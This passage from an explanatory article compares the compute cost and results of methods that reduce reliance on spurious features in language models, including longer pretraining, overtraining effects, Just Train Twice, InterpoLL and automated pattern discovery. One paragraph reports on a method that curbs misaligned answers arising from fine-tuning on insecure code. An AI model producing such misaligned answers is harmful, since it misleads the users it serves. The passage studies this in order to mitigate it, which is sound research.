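| BERT base's pretraining instead of random weights | 140 | 12.6 | 11 |
| RoBERTa base's pretraining instead of BERT base's | 7,400 | 11.6 | 640 |
| 20 passes of fine-tuning instead of 3 | 0.85 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
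| Auxiliary data for BERT base | 2.5 | 5.7 | 0.4 |

Of the four methods, longer fine-tuning has the least certain gain. The estimate compares Tu and colleagues' score of 62.5% with an earlier published score of 53.8%, and Bhargava and colleagues got scores 15 points apart just by using two different training programs. Even if only a quarter of the gain is due to the extra passes, longer fine-tuning still takes the least compute per point gained.

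### Who pays

It would be unfair to attribute all of the pretraining compute to the gains on HANS, because the same pretrained model also improves ordinary accuracy, and people fine-tune it for many other tasks. Its developers train it once, and anyone can download it. If 7,600 projects use RoBERTa base, each project's share of the pretraining compute is about as much as one fine-tuning run uses.

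RoBERTa base, which had more pretraining than BERT large, scored 74.1% on HANS, compared with 71.4% for BERT large. BERT large also has nearly three times as many parameters, so each fine-tuning run and each prediction takes nearly three times as much compute. For users, a small model with more pretraining is therefore the better choice, because its developers do the extra pretraining.

Each task's team has to do its own training on the auxiliary data. The mixture for MNLI has about 3.5 times as many examples as MNLI alone, and the mixture for QQP has about 3.7 times as many as QQP alone. The table assumes 20 passes over the whole mixture, which may be too many, because each training step used 16 target examples and at most 16 auxiliary ones. If Tu and colleagues counted passes over the target data only, multi-task training at most doubled the compute.

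A team also has to find out which auxiliary datasets help. Tu and colleagues trained the full MNLI mixture and three versions with one dataset left out, five times each. Together these took up to as much compute as 57 single-task runs. Ten candidate datasets would give 1,023 possible mixtures, so in practice a team has to rely on judgement about which tasks are related.

A more serious problem is that selecting training data by ordinary validation scores leads to the wrong choice. BERT base scored 84.5% on MNLI with no auxiliary data, 84.3% with everything except SNLI, and 83.7% with the full mixture, while its HANS scores rose in that order. A team that saw only the MNLI scores would have used no auxiliary data. To choose well, it would have needed a challenge set that tests for the shortcut, which means it would already have had to suspect the shortcut.

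### Whether more pretraining keeps paying

Developers now pretrain far longer than they once thought efficient. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter for the best use of a fixed computing budget. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. By the rule of thumb that training computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, its pretraining took about 460 times as much computation as RoBERTa base's.

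Springer and colleagues took published versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on general benchmarks. It performed about as well as the version pretrained on 1.5 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, so the decline may start later for larger models.

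They explain the decline by growing sensitivity to changes in the weights. In small models that they pretrained themselves, adding random noise of a fixed size did more damage the longer the pretraining had lasted. Their theory uses a two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest features of its data first. When it learns one more feature, of strength σ, its loss after the noise changes by at least

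σ(2dγ² − σ)

where d is the number of dimensions and γ the size of the noise. Learning the feature lowers the loss by σ², but the noise now has one more feature to disturb, and that costs at least 2dγ²σ. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², each new one does more harm than good.

Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate reduces the damage but can leave the model worse at its new task. Springer and colleagues tested a 30-million-parameter model, using the learning rate that worked best for each new task. With very long pretraining, performance still got worse on two of the tasks, including RTE, a small inference dataset.

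*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes much of the effect to gradually lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining, as most developers do. A lower rate lets the model settle where the loss is sharper, meaning it rises more steeply when the weights change. In the standard account, training at learning rate η keeps the sharpness near 2/η, so a tenfold cut in the rate allows ten times the sharpness. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant. When the rate fell, sharpness and forgetting during fine-tuning both jumped.

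Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The number of tokens probably matters too, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero for all of their own small models and still found that longer pretraining made them more fragile.

If sharpness is the problem, developers can train against it. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation for small changes:

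loss of pretrained ability ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature in that direction

Their main remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step it moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Training therefore favours weights that still work well when changed slightly. In a 60-million-parameter model, this cut forgetting after fine-tuning on code by 80%, compared with a normally pretrained model that had learned the code equally well.

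The second gradient roughly doubles the compute needed for each step, but developers can use the method only at the end of training. Watts and colleagues applied it to the last 50 billion tokens of training for a 1-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 4 trillion, which added only about 1% to the total compute. This reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%. Higher learning rates and a shorter final decay also helped, without requiring extra compute.

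All three teams measured general ability rather than reliance on a shortcut. A model that forgets grammar during fine-tuning would presumably depend more on word overlap, but nobody seems to have tested overtrained models on HANS. On CivilComments, RoBERTa did worse than BERT on the worst group, which is the clearest sign that more pretraining can stop reducing reliance on spurious features.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

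Several methods that need less compute rely on networks learning shortcuts first. A model that has learned little else will get the minority examples wrong, so its mistakes can be used to roughly identify those examples, even if nobody knows what they have in common.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) proposed the simplest version in *Just Train Twice*. They train a model briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model from scratch with those examples repeated λ times. In the invented dataset from the first section, the first model would get the 200 minority examples wrong and the other 9,800 right. With λ = 49, the two groups would have equal weight, and word overlap would no longer predict the label.

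In practice, few of the first model's mistakes would be exceptions to the overlap shortcut. BERT base gets about 15% of MNLI's held-out pairs wrong. At the same rate on the training set, it would flag some 60,000 pairs, of which at most 727 are non-entailments with full overlap. The rest would be hard or mislabelled pairs, or exceptions to other shortcuts. The first model can also make too few mistakes. Ravuru and Srivastava left the method out of their CivilComments tests because their BERT misclassified only about 3% of the comments, too few for the second stage to work.

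*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) and *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) both start with a deliberately weak model. Utama and colleagues train it on a small sample of the data, while Sanh and colleagues use a very small network. The main model then trains alongside it, for example with He and colleagues' method from the first section. He and colleagues had to choose what information their limited classifier received, but the weak model receives the full input and learns the easy features on its own.

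Last-layer retraining, from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's *Last layer re-training is sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations* (2022), takes the least computing. It trains only a new output layer on a small balanced set, as in Izmailov and colleagues' measurements, so it requires labels for the spurious feature, but only on a few examples.

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, compared these methods with their own, InterpoLL, which also starts from a weak model's mistakes. For each example that the weak model gets right, InterpoLL picks one that it gets wrong and that has the same label, then mixes the main model's representations of the two:

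z = (1 − λ) · f(easy example) + λ · f(hard example)

with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. An entailment with high overlap might take in up to half of the representation of an entailment with low overlap. The label stays the same while the spurious feature becomes fainter, so the main model has to look for what the two examples share.

The table gives their results for BERT base, averaged over five runs, and the hours of training on MNLI.

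| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | CivilComments, minority groups | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.9 | 62.4 | 90.2 | 33.8 | 63.5 | 4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 84.4 | 72.3 | 89.4 | 53.5 | 69.8 | 4 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1 | 71.8 | 89.3 | 52.5 | 69.9 | 8 |
| Weak first model | 83.8 | 71.8 | 88.3 | 53.2 | 67.9 | 6 |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 | 75.6 | 89.8 | 56.9 | 73.9 | 5 |

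Just Train Twice raised HANS accuracy by 9.4 points with one extra fine-tuning run. On PAWS it gained 18.7 points, about twice what auxiliary data achieved in Tu and colleagues' experiments, and probably with less compute. RoBERTa's additional pretraining raised HANS accuracy by 11.6 points but took as much compute as thousands of fine-tuning runs. More compute didn't guarantee a larger gain. CNC, a method that reshapes the model's representations, took 39 hours and reached 72.4% on HANS.

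These figures may overstate how well the methods that need fewer resources work. Korakakis and colleagues list Just Train Twice among the methods that need prior knowledge of the minority examples, presumably because people usually tune it on validation data with group labels. Gourabathina and colleagues got only 51.0% from it on CivilComments without such labels. Ravuru and Srivastava found that last-layer retraining did not help on HANS, which conflicts with the result above, and their ordinary BERT scored ten points lower on HANS before retraining.

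One result in the InterpoLL paper is hard to believe. When 5% of the training labels were made wrong at random, ordinary BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.9% to 41.8%, while InterpoLL still reached 64.8%. When Mishra and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels on film reviews, RoBERTa lost only about six points in one of their two sets of results. BERT's much larger drop with only 5% of labels wrong suggests that something else went wrong in training.

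InterpoLL also improves models with better pretraining. It raised RoBERTa large from 74.7% to 80.1% on HANS and from 45.4% to 60.5% on PAWS. It raised T5 with 3 billion parameters from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS and from 51.2% to 65.1% on PAWS. On PAWS, BERT large with InterpoLL (59.4%) beat T5 without it (51.2%), though T5 has about nine times as many parameters. All of these PAWS scores are below the roughly 69% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

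The methods differ in how they change the model's representation of the shortcut. Korakakis and colleagues measured how easily a classifier could read word overlap from each model's representation, with higher scores meaning easier. Ordinary BERT scored 2.9, Just Train Twice 3.9 and InterpoLL 2.7. Just Train Twice therefore seems to make a model use overlap more selectively while representing it more clearly, which could matter if someone later fine-tunes the model on other biased data.

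### Cheap methods for post-training

The gradient method of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, described in the previous section, also requires two training runs. Blocking the unwanted direction in the second run adds almost no compute, so the method uses about as much as two ordinary runs.

Their theorem says when the first run finds the right direction. Let S be the strength of the push that the unwanted trait gives the weights, T the strength of the task's average push, and r the number of directions over which the task spreads. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and leaving aside an error that shrinks with more data, the match is at least

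1 − 2T / (S√r)

If the trait's influence is ten times as strong as the task's and the task spreads over 16 directions, the match is at least 0.95. If the trait's influence is half as strong as the task's, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

On insecure code, the method did better than a version that used labelled examples of misaligned answers to find the direction. With labels, 0.6% of coherent answers were misaligned after one pass through the data and 3.3% after two. Without labels, none were misaligned after two or three passes. On financial advice, the method prevented only about a quarter of the drop in quality caused by ordinary fine-tuning. The model scored 1.69 on a five-point scale before any fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with the method.

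Tie examples, the remedy of Moya and colleagues for preference training, cost more data but not much more computing. A tie, or pair of equally good responses, affects the weights in proportion to

tanh(m/2) × (difference in spurious features)

where m is how strongly the model already prefers one response to the other. A tie between responses that the model rates equally has no effect. Moya and colleagues therefore train once without ties, score all the candidate ties by the size of m, and train again with the highest-scoring ones. Scoring needs only predictions, which take about a third of the computing of training on the same text.

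In the hotel task, 300 ties chosen this way worked better than 750 random ones. In a second task, people always preferred the safer response, but in training it usually also had more emojis. When the researchers reversed the emoji pattern, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 68.4% with 500 chosen ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones. The researchers again had to know the spurious feature to make the ties, but not to score them. If people marked pairs of real responses as equally good, a strong preference by the model within a pair would be a sign that it relies on something irrelevant, even if no one knew what.

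### Turning an unknown feature into a known one

Once someone has identified a feature, all the methods that need its name become available. Automated discovery tries to supply that name cheaply.

*CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to label the main concept in each review, such as food. It then trains a small network on top of a frozen language model to remove that concept from the model's representation, while a second network checks that the rest can still be recovered. The F1 score rose by about 10 points on film reviews and 2 on business reviews, and training took about a tenth as long as it does for methods that have a language model write new examples. But the researchers used the same GPT-4o labels to build the biased training set and the balanced test set. The experiment therefore shows that the method removes the concepts it was given, without showing that a real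 classifier relies on them.

Ravuru and Srivastava check that second point with the edits described earlier, which remove a pattern from real examples. In a manual check of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label. Their system looks for patterns in 5,000 training examples and keeps only those that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. Each pattern is a piece of code, so running it over the training set produces group labels with almost no compute.

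As a control, they ran the system on film reviews, where words like "wonderful" correlate with the label because they express the sentiment. It found strong associations, but removing any of these patterns while preserving the sentiment did not significantly change the classifier's answers. On CivilComments, it found six of the eight annotated identities without seeing the annotations, missing only "male" and "female". A simple search for the words most associated with toxicity found only insults.

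The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the best method that used the discovered patterns, averaged over three runs.

| | BERT base | RoBERTa base |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, ordinary fine-tuning | 52.4 | 74.5 |
| HANS, with discovered patterns | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| CivilComments worst group, ordinary fine-tuning | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| CivilComments worst group, with discovered patterns | 71.8 | 72.1 |

For BERT on CivilComments, this result is slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues got by retraining the last layer with hand-made group labels. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

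Even with the patterns known, the most effective correction differed between datasets. The best method on HANS, which combined a limited classifier with extra weight for rare combinations of pattern and label, reached only 64.7% on CivilComments with BERT. Last-layer retraining was best on CivilComments but did not improve results on HANS. A team without a challenge set would have had to guess which method to use. The system also can't find shortcuts that are too complex to express in a short piece of code, such as a topic or a general style.

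Whether pretraining or pattern discovery helped more depended on the dataset. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa raised the HANS score by 22 points, far more than pattern discovery did for BERT. On CivilComments, the switch lowered the score by three points, while pattern discovery raised it by 13. Combining RoBERTa with the discovered patterns gave the highest score on both datasets.
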